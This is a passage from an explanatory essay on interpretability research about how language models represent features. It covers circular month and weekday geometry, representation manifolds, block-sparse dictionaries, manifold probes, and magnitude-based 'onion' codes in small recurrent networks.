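| cos 3θ and sin 3θ | 0.25 (twice) | 0.27 |

Each pattern, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of the day vectors. Principal component analysis subtracts the average, which removes the constant coordinate. The largest remaining coordinates are 0.64 cos θ and 0.64 sin θ, which place the days on a circle in calendar order. This circle accounts for 72% of the variation among the seven vectors.

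The order comes from the association fading with distance. If every pair of different days had the same association of one third, the six non-constant eigenvalues would all be 0.67 and no plane would stand out. The value of 1 for a day with itself hardly matters, because changing it shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount.

The argument for separate features depends on the smaller coordinates. Since no eigenvalue is zero, the seven vectors are linearly independent, so every yes-or-no question about the day has a linear probe, including the one about Monday, Wednesday and Friday. A probe for Tuesday can return exactly 1 for Tuesday and 0 for each other day, even when several days are present. It is about 1.5 times as sensitive to random noise as it would be if the seven vectors were perpendicular, which is a modest increase. A plot of the first two components can therefore show a circle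 even though all seven directions remain fully separable.

### From the calculation to Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues proved the general result. If words are evenly spaced on a cycle, their association depends only on distance, and the embedding has enough dimensions, then the coordinates come in sine and cosine pairs. The Fourier transform of the association function gives the size of each pair. They also worked out the case in which association falls exponentially with distance. For many evenly spaced words, the size of the *n*-th pair is then proportional to

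1/√(1 + σ²π²*n*²),

where σ is the range of the association, in units of half a cycle. Slow patterns are larger than fast ones, so the first two components show a simple loop.

The faster patterns bend this loop, so the months form a saddle shape in three dimensions. Olah had suspected that networks bend curves through extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart. The calculation gives a different reason for at least some of the bending, since the word embeddings are trained only to match the associations.

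They tested the theory on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text and a vocabulary of 25,000. As predicted, the association between months depended mainly on the interval between them and fell off roughly exponentially. They left "May" out of the component analysis because it is also a common verb, and the embeddings then formed the expected circle. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, gave a similar circle for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The theory matched the relative sizes of the patterns better than their absolute scale.

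They then removed the apparent cause by setting the association between every two months to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so each month's associations with the rest of the vocabulary reflect its place in the year. In a smaller test, adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

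This helps the case for single directions because it shows that a ring can arise with no calendar task and no direct link between the months. But it also gives some support to the opposing view. Karkada and colleagues explain the ring by a hidden variable, the time of year, which influences a large part of the vocabulary. That variable is cyclic, so describing it linearly takes two coordinates. In the calculation, the sine and cosine have equal eigenvalues, so the statistics determine a plane but no particular axis within it. Karkada and colleagues call the resulting shapes manifolds and do not argue that the features are one-dimensional. Their theorem explains the geometry under either choice of unit.

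Text statistics alone do not determine the geometry inside a language model either. When the prompt contained only the month's name, Gemma's representation of "May" stayed off the circle of months in every layer. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded from layer to layer. The model used the context to move the word to its place on the circle, which fixed word embeddings cannot do.

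### A ring built from one-dimensional features

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues argue more directly for single directions, because they know in advance what the features are. They trained an autoencoder on lists of which words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each list covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has 10,000 entries, set to 1 for a word that occurs and 0 for a word that doesn't. The network compresses a list **f** to a much shorter vector W**f** and then tries to recover it as

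ReLU(Wᵀ W**f** + **b**).

Every word has one direction, a column of W, and one number for its presence. The features are one-dimensional by construction and combine by addition. Yet with 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in their first two principal components. Three-dimensional plots of the months showed further structure. A decoder without a ReLU recovered which months were present with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, although no two month vectors were perpendicular.

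Some of the overlap between features is useful here, although the standard account of superposition treats it as noise. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of the target of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contain "Christmas", the other words, such as "December", bring the reconstruction closer to 1. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, so a passage that only lists the months does not trigger a false "Christmas". Elhage and colleagues had noticed a hint of this in 2022, when some correlated features in their small networks merged into one, which they compared to principal component analysis.

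This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing *d* features separately and filtering out the interference takes a total squared weight of about *d*, while projecting them onto the *m* most important shared directions takes only *m*. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. In the experiments, weight decay preserved clusters of related words in networks that would otherwise have lost them.

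The two theories differ on what happens when a network has spare dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations. It placed them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve. On Wikipedia, the month circle also disappeared as the network grew, before the ordered arrangement of the rarer Roman numerals did. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the ring survives with any number of dimensions above the minimum, because the vectors must reproduce the associations and perpendicular vectors would not. Language models learn to predict the next token, which differs from the training task in either theory. Prieto and colleagues did find a month circle in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared,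 a task close to the autoencoder's.

### Circles without correlations

The same paper shows that some circles have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so there were no correlations for the network to learn, but it still learned circles. When they kept only the directions for the relevant sines and cosines and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they removed only those directions, it fell to 3%.

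They call these directions *value-coding* because the position along one gives a quantity, such as a cosine or a latitude. A *presence-coding* feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "April". The distinction narrows their claim. They conclude that circles like the one formed by the months are not necessarily evidence against one-dimensional features, since compression can produce circles from such features. They do not conclude that every circle arises this way, and they accept that value-coding features may be an exception to intensity as scaling.

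To tell the two kinds of circle apart, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement follows the co-occurrence of the features in the data. This works well for modular addition, where no pair of features co-occurs more than any other, but it is much less useful for weekdays and months in a language model. Their co-occurrence in text is cyclic, but so is the calendar arithmetic a model might learn, and both would put the days in the same order. A month could also be both kinds of feature at once, with a direction for its name and coordinates for its place in the year. Prieto and colleagues leave this possibility to future work.

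### Does this answer Mendel?

Mendel objected that a complete list of features leaves out their arrangement, such as the order of the days of the week. He considered adding the correlations between features, but doubted that a large table of correlations counts as something a person understands. He thought the dictionary vectors themselves wouldn't count either, because providing them would be like offering a network's weights as an explanation of the network.

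A commenter on Mendel's post pointed out that a full table of correlations would determine the arrangement. But for the 100 million features in Mendel's example, the table would have to cover about five quadrillion pairs.

For the months of the year, the statistical account does better than a table of all 66 pairs. A single rule, that the association between two months fades exponentially with the time between them, reproduces their arrangement fairly well. A person can understand that rule and check it against the text without looking inside the network. So Mendel can explain the order of the months instead of treating it as a brute fact about the vectors.

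The answer requires more than the simplest version of superposition, because the rule depends on the distance between months on a cycle, and a list of twelve month features doesn't include a cycle. Someone who wants to keep single directions must also explain how related features are placed. Mendel listed adding such an explanation to superposition as one possible outcome.

It is also unclear how far such rules extend. Besides months, Karkada and colleagues found similar regularities for historical years and for US states, with distance on the map in place of time. Real events can disturb these rules. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. They also say their theory does not yet explain the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as kinds of animal. Mendel thought that rich structure was probably everywhere in activation space, so rules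 for a few families of concepts would cover only a small part of what he wanted explained.

### Where a circle comes from and what it does

Mendel also claimed that the arrangement of features matters to the model's computation, so the model would be less able to use a space with the same features in the wrong places. Evidence about how a circle originates neither supports nor undermines this claim.

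The word embeddings arrange the months in a circle without doing any calendar computation, so a circular plot is weak evidence that a language model uses a circle to work out which month comes five months after November. Prieto and colleagues also found that words their autoencoder reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered with related words. This is a further reason for caution, because it shows that a network can place a feature near related ones while storing little else about it.

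A circle that began as a by-product of text statistics could still become useful, because later layers may learn during training to use the geometry they receive from earlier ones. Karkada and colleagues think models do use such structure, and they treat its use as a separate research question from its origin. If later layers read an angle from the weekday plane, an explanation of the model's behaviour has to include that angle, even if the plane first arose from seven separate features. If they only check for particular days, seven directions are enough. Co-occurrence counts can't distinguish these cases, but changing the angle inside a running model and observing its answers could.

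## The case for curved surfaces as the unit

Some researchers treat a whole shape, such as the loop of months or the curve of years, as the basic object and call it a representation manifold. On this view, a dictionary vector that responds to the 1960s is only a piece of a timeline. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, such as a curve, a loop or the surface of a sphere. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that they use the word partly by convention and partly in the hope that real activations meet the strict definition, since nobody knows whether they do.

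### Distances between values and between vectors

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives the most formal account. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the values are the days of the year, and the distance is the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way around the year. A yes-or-no feature is the special case with a single value.

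They write an activation vector as

**x** = ρ₁**v**₁ + ρ₂**v**₂ + …

Each **v** is a vector of length 1 that represents one feature's current value, and each ρ is a positive number for how strongly that feature is present. Two assumptions then connect the values to the vectors:

- *Continuous correspondence*: every value has its own unit vector, and nearby values have nearby vectors. It follows that an interval of values becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a circle of values becomes a loop.
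- *Similarity reflects distance*: for two values a short distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(*d*²), where g is a smooth function that decreases from 1 as *d* grows from zero.

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart. For small *d*, *c* is about 1 + g′(0)*d*², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0))·*d* apart, which is a fixed multiple of *d*. A path along the shape is made up of such small steps, so its length is the same multiple of the length of the matching path through the concept's values. This is the main theorem, and it means that measuring along the shape recovers a concept's distances, up to the choice of unit.

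Measuring distance along the shape matters because cosine similarity can misrank points that are far apart. Suppose the date at angle θ has the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ)/√2. Dates separated by an angle Δ then have a cosine similarity of (cos Δ + cos 2Δ)/2, which is −0.5 for dates four months apart and 0 for dates six months apart. Cosine similarity would therefore put January closer to July than to May, but distance along the loop gives the right order.

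Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network might bend a curve through more dimensions than it seems to need. If a network stores temperature *t* as one coordinate, a linear probe can read *t* but not its distance from 20 degrees. Adding a coordinate for *t*² lets the probe compute *t*² − 40*t* + 400, the squared distance from 20. Bending the curve through more dimensions therefore lets the next layer read more functions of the same value in one linear step. They found such bends in the weekday and month circles from Mistral 7B, which also vary along a third component not shown in the original two-dimensional plots.

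### Tests on dates, colours and years

To test the theory, they took vectors for dates and colour names from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They also reused GPT-2 activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted for years of the twentieth century. They estimated distance along each shape by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route through the links.

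For dates, the correlation between distance along the loop and distance in the calendar was 0.97. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched it only weakly. Years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and obtained a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

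The result for years is weaker evidence than its correlation suggests. Any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself can match an interval perfectly if you can choose how the values are spaced, so the test is demanding only when the distances are set independently. The distances for dates came from the calendar, but the researchers chose a logarithmic spacing for years after the obvious distance had failed. They also had to project the embeddings for dates and colours onto a few principal components before the distances fitted, and the components they dropped often had clear structure too. They explain this by saying that the similarities the model encodes are richer than the simple distances they tried.

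### Two ways to cover a circle

If the shape is the real unit, a sparse autoencoder, which can return only directions, has to represent it with a group of them. Bhalla and colleagues set out to define when such a group succeeds. They model an activation as a sum of points, with one point from each of the few shapes that are active:

**x** = **m**₁ + **m**₂ + …, where each **m***ᵢ* lies on its own low-dimensional manifold.

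If every manifold is a straight ray, this *additive mixture of manifolds* reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

An autoencoder *captures* a manifold if one small, fixed group of dictionary vectors can reconstruct every point on it. It *tiles* the manifold if different vectors cover different regions. The weekday circle can illustrate both. One dictionary has vectors along the two axes of the plane, and another has a vector for each day:

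| Point on the circle | Capture with axis vectors | Tiling with day vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (1, 0) | 1.00 × (1, 0) | 1.00 × Monday |
| Tuesday (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.78 × (0, 1) | 1.00 × Tuesday |
| Halfway between them (0.90, 0.43) | 0.90 × (1, 0) + 0.43 × (0, 1) | 0.55 × Monday + 0.55 × Tuesday |
| Thursday (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.90 × (−1, 0) + 0.43 × (0, 1) | 1.00 × Thursday |

Two axis vectors would be enough if coefficients could be negative. Because ReLU removes negative coefficients, each axis needs a pair of opposite vectors, which makes four. Tiling takes seven vectors, but their coefficients add up to 1 for every day, compared with an average of 1.27 for the axis vectors. A training penalty on the size of the coefficients therefore favours tiling when the dictionary has room. The tiling vectors are also easier to label.

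Bhalla and colleagues proved that an ideal sparse decoder will capture a manifold that occupies *k* dimensions if *k* of the dictionary's vectors span those dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and any two dictionary vectors overlap by less than 1/(2*k* − 1). For a plane (*k* = 2), the limit is one third. Vectors for neighbouring days of the week overlap by 0.62, well above that limit, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary with one vector per day.

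Tiling comes in two forms. In *shattering*, each region has its own vectors and they rarely fire together, as in the table. In *dilution*, the regions overlap, so many vectors fire at every point, but no small group accounts for the whole shape. A dictionary with twenty vectors around the weekday circle, six of which respond to Tuesday, would be an example of dilution.

### From artificial shapes to Llama

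They first trained autoencoders on sums of known shapes, so that they could check whether the autoencoders recovered them. The 48 shapes included circles, spheres, Möbius strips and rolled-up sheets, placed at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each autoencoder had 512 dictionary vectors and could use a fixed number of them per input. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when that number was about four. They broke the shapes up and shared vectors among unrelated ones when it was lower, and diluted the shapes when it was much higher.

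Bhalla and colleagues then trained 25 autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They mainly analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the layer's activations. They collected activations for nine concepts, including days, temperatures, ages, colours and years. For each concept, they selected dictionary vectors one at a time, always adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. If an autoencoder had captured a shape, the explained variance would have stopped rising once they had selected about as many vectors as the shape has dimensions. On average it kept rising well beyond that point, which indicates dilution.

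Some of the vectors for years responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to a decade. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these as pieces of a helix. But a defender of single directions could call "ends in 7" and "the 1960s" good features, especially since people write years in digits. The experiment shows that no small group of dictionary vectors reproduces the curve, but not that the curve is more fundamental than the pieces.

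Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that their dictionary vectors matched poorly. When they compared responses only on the points of one manifold, however, the autoencoders agreed closely. The autoencoders captured the same shape but divided it into different directions, as one would expect if the choice of directions were arbitrary. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, though, because all of the autoencoders reconstructed the same activations fairly accurately and so had to preserve their geometry.

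### Do curves crowd out other features?

In the scaling model of Michaud and colleagues, β describes how fast the error on a shape falls with more vectors, and α describes how fast features become rarer. Curved features crowd out rarer ones if β is smaller than α. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05 and could use at least 10,000 vectors on a single sphere. For α, the researchers considered borrowing the exponents from scaling laws for language models, which are 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study, but called this highly speculative. With either value, hollow spheres would crowd out rarer features.

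For shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, adding more vectors stopped helping at about two per dimension. This is the capture solution from the table, with a pair of opposite vectors for each axis. A likely reason is that a Tuesday point far enough from the centre exceeds any fixed threshold on the Monday vector, so the vectors can no longer divide the shape into narrow tiles.

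Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding in real dictionaries, since vectors that tile the same curve should point in nearly the same direction. In autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, few vectors had a close neighbour. Some dictionaries contained between 10 and 100 vectors with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they inspected, all of those neighbours had stopped firing. Close neighbours were more common in a dictionary for InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, although these may just be duplicates. There is therefore little evidence that dictionaries for language models pack vectors densely along curves. This is compatible with the Llama results, because dilution does not require such packing.

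### Regrouping the fragments

Someone who already has a dictionary may be able to find the shapes by grouping its vectors. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues point out that vectors which jointly capture a plane can be at right angles to each other. They instead used the Ising model, from the physics of magnets, which treats each dictionary vector as on or off. They fit one number for how often each vector fires and another, called a coupling, for whether each pair fires together more or less often than expected given the rest of the dictionary. Vectors that capture a shape together should have positive couplings, and vectors that shatter it should have negative ones, because a Monday vector and a Thursday vector, for example, don't fire together. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore a reason to group two vectors.

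In a very small test on nine vectors, three each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three concepts cleanly and cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole dictionary for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Engels's team had found nothing interesting when they grouped vectors by how often they fired together. The Ising model discounts vectors that fire on almost everything, which may explain the difference. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of regrouping a workaround until better tools exist.

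### Dictionaries made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built such a tool at Goodfire, with several of the same researchers. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces each dictionary vector with a block of *b* vectors. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

1. Compute *b* coefficients for every block, any of which may be negative.
2. Calculate the length of each block's list of coefficients.
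3. Keep the *k* blocks with the greatest lengths and set the others to zero.
4. Add up the vectors of the remaining blocks, multiplied by their coefficients.

One block with two vectors can hold the whole weekday circle. The length of its coefficient vector shows how strongly the text is about a weekday, and the ratio of the coefficients shows which one. Rotating the axes inside a block doesn't change any lengths, so no direction within it is special.

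In Fel and colleagues' own tests on sums of artificial shapes, a block explained 93–97% of the variance of the shape it matched, compared with about 53% for a standard autoencoder. The setup favours blocks because the data came from the model the method assumes, and because each shape is scored only on the one unit that best predicts its presence. In a standard autoencoder that unit is a single direction, which can explain at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle, however well the rest of the dictionary does.

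Their comparison on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, is fairer. They counted the bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed accuracy, including the choice of active units, their coefficients, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Blocks need fewer bits mostly because the choice of active units takes less to specify. Specifying 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three vectors, the equivalent choice in an ordinary dictionary of the same size is 30 vectors out of 3,000, which takes about 239 bits. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and two to four vectors per block worked best. Even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

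Other results concern how interpretable the blocks are. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that each detect curves in a narrow range of orientations. A standard autoencoder divides the orientations in a similar way, but a single block covered all of them. On DINOv3, maps of where concepts were active in an image were about five times smoother with blocks of four than with single directions. Two blocks tracked sunlight and shadow across twelve rendered objects.

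All of these tests used image models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language poorly, because its concepts may be hierarchical or depend on order in time. If they are right, the best measured evidence for the new unit may not carry over to language models, where the weekday circles first appeared. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) proposes letting blocks differ in size, which would suit a network whose concepts have different numbers of dimensions.

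### A probe that learns the curve

When researchers already know which concept they want, they do not need a dictionary. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a probe that recovers the manifold of one labelled concept from activations that also contain much else. An ordinary probe for the release year of a song tries to predict the year. This probe also chooses what to predict. It searches for a smooth function of the year, f₁, that a linear probe can read as accurately as possible, then for a function f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. In a second stage, it finds the direction **u***ᵢ* in which activations move as each function changes. The estimated curve is

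**u**₁f₁(year) + **u**₂f₂(year) + …

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2 7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The most readable function of the release year was close to the year itself, so on this measure the probe did no better than an ordinary one. For places, the most readable function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. The probe also found many other functions that a probe for fixed targets would miss. After a rotation that made these functions easier to interpret, the functions of time picked out individual decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on new titles, and many of the functions of place picked out individual states. These comparisons are with ordinary linear probes, so they do not show a gain over sparse autoencoders.

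The method assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the text, which is probably not true of release dates. If older songs are more often jazz, the average activation for 1955 includes some of the network's representation of jazz, and the probe will count it as part of the representation of the year. The method may also need tens of thousands of labelled examples for a large model.

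### How this differs from a larger feature

Modell and colleagues adapted their formula for a sum of manifolds from the one Engels and colleagues proposed for multidimensional features, and the two are almost the same. If the coordinates of the weekday feature in Engels and colleagues' work trace a circle, that feature contributes a point on a manifold. Both formulas add the contributions of different features, so features still compose by addition.

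Some of the disagreement is therefore only about words. Bhalla and colleagues say manifolds are outside the scope of the linear representation hypothesis, meaning the version with one direction per concept. Modell considers manifolds compatible with the hypothesis because linear probes can still read functions of the concept.

The two views differ on what counts as a complete description. Someone who only enlarges the feature could stop after describing a plane and the distribution of points in it, while someone who treats the manifold as the unit also wants to know how distances along the shape correspond to distances between values. The views also count dimensions differently. On the manifold view, time is a one-dimensional concept even if its curve bends through five dimensions of activation space. Modell treats latitude and longitude, the standard example of a feature that splits in two,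 as a single concept represented by one curved sheet. The block-sparse featurizer is closer to the enlarged feature than its purpose suggests, since each block is a flat subspace and the curve only appears when someone plots the activations inside it.

The definitions differ most on whether a longer vector always means more of the same value. Modell and colleagues guarantee this by giving each value its own unit vector and keeping strength as a separate number. The definition that Bhalla and colleagues use has no separate number for strength. It allows flat disks and rolled-up sheets, both of which are in their artificial data, and these can break this rule, as a flat spiral of years would. In Llama, temperatures and ages lie roughly along lines. If such a line misses zero, each value still has its own direction, but if it runs straight out from zero, only length distinguishes one value from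 another. Principal component plots can't show which is true, because the method subtracts the average first.

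## The case that linear features are the wrong unit: storing position by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found onion representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of tokens. Roughly, the direction of a token's contribution shows which token it is, and the size shows its position. Unlike circular representations, this code challenges the claim that features behave linearly.

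### A memory with gates

A recurrent network's running vector, called the hidden state, is its only record of the sequence it has read. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which control how much each new token changes the hidden state. At every step, the network computes a candidate vector **u** from the new token and the old state, then mixes the two:

new **h** = (1 − **z**) ⊙ old **h** + **z** ⊙ **u**

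The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The update gate **z** has a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A value of 1 replaces the channel's old content with the new content, and a value of 0 leaves the old content unchanged. The network recomputes **z** at every step.

In the repeat task, a network reads between one and nine random tokens from a set of 30 symbols, then a marker, and must output the same tokens in the same order. Because the tokens are random, it cannot predict any of them from the others. While repeating, it receives each token it produces as its next input, and this feedback is essential. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs on a million such sequences, with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers. Those with at least 128 numbers repeated almost every test sequence correctly, while those with 48 and 64 repeated 95% and 97% correctly.

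### Looking for separate compartments

Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own subspace of the hidden state, as the linear representation hypothesis would suggest. They tested this by swapping parts of two states. Suppose one state stores the sequence X, d, Y, c and the other stores b, 4, a, 1. If positions have separate subspaces, copying the contents of positions 1 and 3 from the other state into the first state should make the network output b, d, a, c.

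To find these subspaces, the researchers learned a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of each rotated axis to at most one position, keeping the GRU's weights fixed. They counted a swap as a success only if the whole output was correct. The swaps always worked with a hidden state of size 1,024 and never worked with one of size 64.

Their second guess was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. Using the feedback, a network that has just output "d" could look up the pair that begins with "d" and output its second member. This cannot be the full method, because it fails when "d" occurs twice. Pairs explained the networks of size 256 well and those of size 128 partly, but like the first guess, they failed at size 64.

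To check whether the search was too weak to find subspaces in such a small state, Csordás and colleagues trained other GRUs that received no feedback while repeating. At size 64, the search for pairs succeeded 95% of the time, so it can find subspaces in a state of 64 numbers when they exist. The check is less informative at size 48, where networks without feedback did not learn the task well and no intervention worked.

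### Gates that close together

A third hypothesis came from the behavior of the gates. In the network of size 1,024, different channels closed sharply at different times, and each group of channels kept whatever token was current when it closed. In the network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

A small example shows how this can store a sequence. Let the tokens be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (−1, 0), and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The sequence a, b, c becomes

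1·(1, 0) + 0.3·(0, 1) + 0.09·(−1, 0) = (0.91, 0.3).

To recover the sequence, find the nearest token at the current scale, subtract it and repeat:

1. The nearest full-sized token to (0.91, 0.3) is a. Subtracting it leaves (−0.09, 0.3).
2. At scale 0.3, the nearest token is b, at (0, 0.3). Subtracting it leaves (−0.09, 0).
3. At scale 0.09, this is exactly c.

A GRU can do the same using feedback. Its output layer picks the token with the largest contribution. The GRU then receives that token as input and removes its contribution, so the next token's contribution becomes the largest.

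The method works only if each token outweighs everything stored after it. If every scale is γ times the previous one, the later scales sum to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, and this factor is below 1 when γ is less than one half. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified model with γ fixed at 0.4 and trained only its token vectors and output layer. All five trained copies solved the task perfectly.

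Numerical precision limits how long a sequence can be. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth token is about 1/1,500 the size of the first. The GRUs still worked well with 16-bit numbers in a format that holds only two or three significant digits. The researchers suggest that many channels carry redundant copies, which compensate for one another's rounding errors.

### Changing one layer of the onion

If this account is right, it should be possible to change one token by removing it at the scale for its position and adding another at the same scale. In the example, changing the second token from b to c gives

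(0.91, 0.3) + 0.3·[(−1, 0) − (0, 1)] = (0.61, 0),

which is exactly how the network would store a, c, c. For the GRUs, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector E for each token and a scale **s** for each position *j*:

new **h** = old **h** + **s***ⱼ* ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token]), where **s***ⱼ* = **g** ⊙ **γ***ʲ* + **β***j* + **b**.

The **γ** term lets the scale shrink exponentially, and the other terms allow a steady drift and a constant. Each of the four learned vectors has one entry per channel. The table compares this edit with the two kinds of swap by how often the network then produced the whole intended sequence.

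| Size of hidden state | One subspace per token | One subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

With **γ** and **β** fixed at 1, which rules out exponential decay, the onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time, so its success depends heavily on the choice of scale.

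But the last row shows that a successful onion edit does not prove that a network uses an onion code. The edit works 94% of the time at size 1,024, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues think this is because the large networks also close their gates in order, and an edit with a separate decay rate for every channel can imitate that pattern. The evidence that the small networks use an onion code is the edit's success where both kinds of swap fail, together with the way the gates close.

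### Why an ordinary probe fails

In the example, no linear probe can identify the third token. For any probe, if D is the gap between its highest and lowest readings for the three token vectors, changing the third token moves the sequence's reading by at most 0.09D, but changing the first two can move it by as much as 1.3D. The readings for different third tokens therefore always overlap. Along the horizontal axis, for instance, (a, b, c) gives 0.91, (a, b, a) gives 1.09 and (a, a, c) gives 1.21, so a sequence ending in a falls between two that end in c.

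The first token is easy to read because the later tokens together add at most 0.39. If the horizontal coordinate is above 0.5, the sequence begins with the token a.

Csordás and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on the final states of the GRUs with 64 numbers. These are the shares of sequences that each probe recovered in full:

| Probe | Sequences recovered |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1% |
| Small non-linear network | 4% |
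| GRU without feedback | 25% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% |
| Onion probe, which repeatedly identifies a token and subtracts it | 97% |

A linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from networks of the same size that had learned the task without feedback. The information is just as complete in the onion networks, so the low scores come from its format. The failure of the small non-linear network shows that even a flexible probe can miss information that is present.

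The onion probe needs only the stored vector, and a network with enough layers could carry out the same nine rounds of peeling in a single pass. Csordás and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say it is impossible to decode an onion without feeding each answer back in. Their results show that the decoders they trained did not learn to decode one in a single pass.

The paper explains the onion as a way to save space. By its count, giving every combination of token and position its own direction would take about 300 directions in a space of 64 dimensions, while an onion needs only 30. But saving space doesn't fully explain the onion. GRUs of size 64 without feedback could not use one, yet they repeated every sequence correctly by storing tokens in a mostly linear way, and did slightly better than the onion networks. Networks with a small state seem to learn the onion only when feedback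 makes it easy to decode.

### Which part of linearity breaks?

Csordás and colleagues present the onion representation as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues classify it as one in their survey. But it breaks only one of the two rules Olah proposed for a linear representation.

*Composition as addition* holds. The stored vector is a sum with one contribution per position, and the onion edit works because a token's contribution does not depend on its neighbours. In the framework of Garg and colleagues, the example can be described precisely by nine yes-or-no features, each with its own vector. The feature "the third token is c", for instance, has the vector 0.09·(−1, 0). Every stored state is the sum of the vectors for the features that are present, which is all the framework's definition of linear representation requires. The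 definition allows different features to share a direction.

*Linear accessibility* fails, because linear probes cannot recover any token after the first. The onion therefore has linear representation without linear accessibility.

*Intensity as scaling* also fails. The vector (0.3, 0) represents both "a is second" and "a is first" at three-tenths strength. The code works only because these features are all-or-nothing, so a weak first token never occurs. Scaling the whole state can also change the sequence it encodes. Doubling (0.91, 0.3) and decoding it in the same way gives a, a, b instead of a stronger version of a, b, c.

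Olah's version of the scaling rule requires every point on a ray from zero to have the same meaning, but here one ray contains "a is first", "a is second" and "a is third". The encoding therefore violates that version even if, as a defender could say, "the second token is a" has no degrees of intensity for a scaling rule to apply to.

Olah wrote in Anthropic's July 2024 notes that if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board". Csordás and colleagues quote him to show how much a counterexample would matter.

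The onion representation only partly undermines Olah's main example, the interpretation of a network's weights. A neuron in the next layer with weights (1, 0) receives 1 from an "a" in first place, 0.3 from one in second place and 0.09 from one in third place. Because contributions still add, we can calculate what each token adds to the neuron's input. But no choice of weights would make a neuron respond to the third token and ignore the first two, so a researcher could not find the stored third token by looking for a neuron that responds to it alone. The explanation has to include the steps by which the network removes the earlier tokens.

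Csordás and colleagues also show that the onion still contains features, in the sense of separate pieces of information that a person can name and edit. They describe an encoder that converts a hidden state into a list of token vectors, one for each position, plus a small remainder. A person can change any item in the list separately and convert the list back into a state with a weighted sum, so only the procedure for finding the items is non-linear.

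### Does the direction really stay the same?

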